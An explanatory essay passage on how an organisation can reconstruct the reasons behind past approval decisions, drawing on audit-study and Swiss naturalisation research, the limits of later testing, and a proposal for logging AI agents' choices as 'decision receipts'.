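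Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, found a worse match, even though they went back to the same employers. They sent 3,002 invented applications to real apprenticeship vacancies in Germany. Eight weeks later, they invited the employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, and 480 completed it. The survey results did not correspond well with the employers' real responses, either for ethnic background or for a less sensitive fact, whether the applicant had dropped out of higher education. Excluding people who made little effort or tended to give socially acceptable answers didn't solve the problem.

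The survey and the real decisions still differed. The researchers counted an unanswered application as a refusal, although the employer might never have read it, and real applications compete with others the researchers couldn't see. But the result is a good reason for a purchasing department to put contrast cases in the ordinary queue instead of relying on a survey.

### When refusals had to be justified

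The secret ballots ended because the Swiss Federal Court ruled in July 2003 that rejected applicants had a right to appeal. Whoever decided an application therefore had to justify a refusal, which secret voters couldn't do. Many other municipalities voted at public assemblies and argued that concerns raised in the meeting could serve as the justification. In 2004 the court found this constitutionally problematic as well. Those concerns may also have been a poor guide to the majority's reasons, since they came from the people who chose to speak.

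About 600 municipalities then had to transfer these decisions to elected councils. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019), in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, found that the share of eligible foreigners who became citizens each year rose by about 60%, from an average of 2.0% to 3.2%. The increase was largest for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia, and close to zero in municipalities where few people voted for the main anti-immigration party.

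Hainmueller and Hangartner think that the councillors' duty to justify refusals mattered more than any difference in tolerance between councillors and voters. They argue that councillors would roughly share the views of the people who elected them, and that greater tolerance would not explain why approvals increased most in the most hostile places. After rejected applicants won appeals, approvals also rose under councils, but not under direct voting. This evidence favours their explanation, though it can't fully separate the effect of the duty from the effect of who made the decisions.

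If they are right, new verdicts that approvers must justify are a poor test of old verdicts they didn't have to justify. An analyst who studied only the councils' decisions could badly underestimate how much origin influenced the earlier votes.

### Notes and messages from the time

Notes and messages written at the time of a verdict don't depend on how the approver decides now. Before searching for them, the analyst should write down what each candidate reason predicts. If the approver relied on the check, they might have asked colleagues whether suppliers had passed, and approvals might cluster soon after the results came in. The analyst should then search the files of both approved and refused requests, including those the candidate rules predicted correctly. Without this comparison, which was missing for the magistrates' notes, a detail can look decisive just because it is mentioned.

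A single dated document can refute a proposed reason. Suppose the approver granted a request on 3 May, but the security team didn't finish checking the supplier until 5 May. The passed check can't have been the reason for the approval unless the approver believed the supplier had already passed.

Finding no mention of the check is weaker evidence. Suppose the approver mentions the check in writing in only 10% of the cases that the check decides. An analyst who searches 20 such files has a 12% chance of finding no mention, and would have to search 29 to bring that chance below 5%. A note that does mention the check still gives only a stated reason, and software may have drafted the note.

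### What no test can settle

If the approver has left, nobody can put new cases to them, and a successor's verdicts are evidence of the successor's reasons. Stand-ins can be very misleading. In the Swiss research, the university sample did not penalize applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia, although those applicants faced by far the largest penalty in the real votes.

An approver who still works there may have changed their mind. The department can check by resubmitting some old requests and counting the reversals. If there are more than the approver's error rate would explain, the new decisions are weak evidence about the old ones. Even if there are few, the approver's reasons may have changed, because the old and new reasons could lead to the same decision on almost every ordinary request.

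A committee may have no single reason for its decision. Suppose one member of a three-person panel refuses a request because it has no quotation, another refuses because it is a rush, and the third approves. Either adding a quotation or removing the rush would have reversed the verdict, so both reasons pass the counterfactual test, although each moved only one member. If the third member had also refused, because of the price, fixing any one problem would still have left two votes against the request, and none of the three reasons would pass the test. An analyst can test the members separately if the log lists individual votes, but not after a secret ballot, when only the totals are available.

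Some possible reasons always occur together in real requests. Suppose the purchasing system gives a supplier an account number if and only if it passes the check. An analyst could not then tell from real requests whether the approver looks at the number or the check. The analyst could invent a request with only one of them, but the approver might refuse it because it looked like a system error. An approver's ultimate aims present the same difficulty, since different aims can lead to the same verdict on every possible request.

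### The least to record at the time

In *The Delegation Blind Spot*, Gupta (2026) considers a similar gap in records of what AI agents choose for their users. Two customers ask their agents to book a hotel. One wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting, but at current prices the same hotel suits both. The booking records look identical, so the company can't tell from them whether to invest in soundproofing or transport links.

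Gupta tested this by giving two language models the preferences of invented customers as numerical weights. The models chose a product for each customer, and Gupta asked whether the logged choices showed which of two improvements the customers as a group would value more. In all 36 comparisons, the log was compatible with either answer. In a smaller follow-up, the models reported each customer's strongest preference instead of choosing a product. These reports settled three of nine comparisons for each model, while the logged choices for the same tasks settled none. A simple program that copied the preferences from the input settled seven.

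So keeping the information was better than having a model report it later, and much better than inferring it from choices. The evidence is limited, because the work is a preprint with no human participants, and Gupta designed the follow-up after seeing the first results. The method was also cautious, so more data might have settled some of the 36 comparisons.

Gupta proposes keeping a "decision receipt" for each choice. It would separate the observed action from preferences the user supplied, inferences the agent made, and outcomes the customer confirmed. It would also list the software versions, the relevant constraints, missing information, and the question the record is meant to answer. The experiment tested only one of these fields, the strongest preference.

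A purchasing department's system can automatically save what the approver had on screen, which files they opened and whether they saw a recommendation. This would capture many reasons now missing from the record, such as the result of a security check. It wouldn't capture a phone call or something the approver already knew, so the approval form needs a space for such facts.

The approver could then answer one question, "What change would have reversed your verdict?" An answer such as "a lapsed check" gives an analyst a contrasting case to test later, whereas "reputable supplier" leaves open what made the supplier reputable. The answer may be wrong, but the department can test it while the approver is still there and the case is fresh. The form should also offer "standing approval, not reviewed", so that people who approve from habit don't have to invent a reason. Each entry needs a label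 showing whether the system captured it, the approver typed it or software drafted it.
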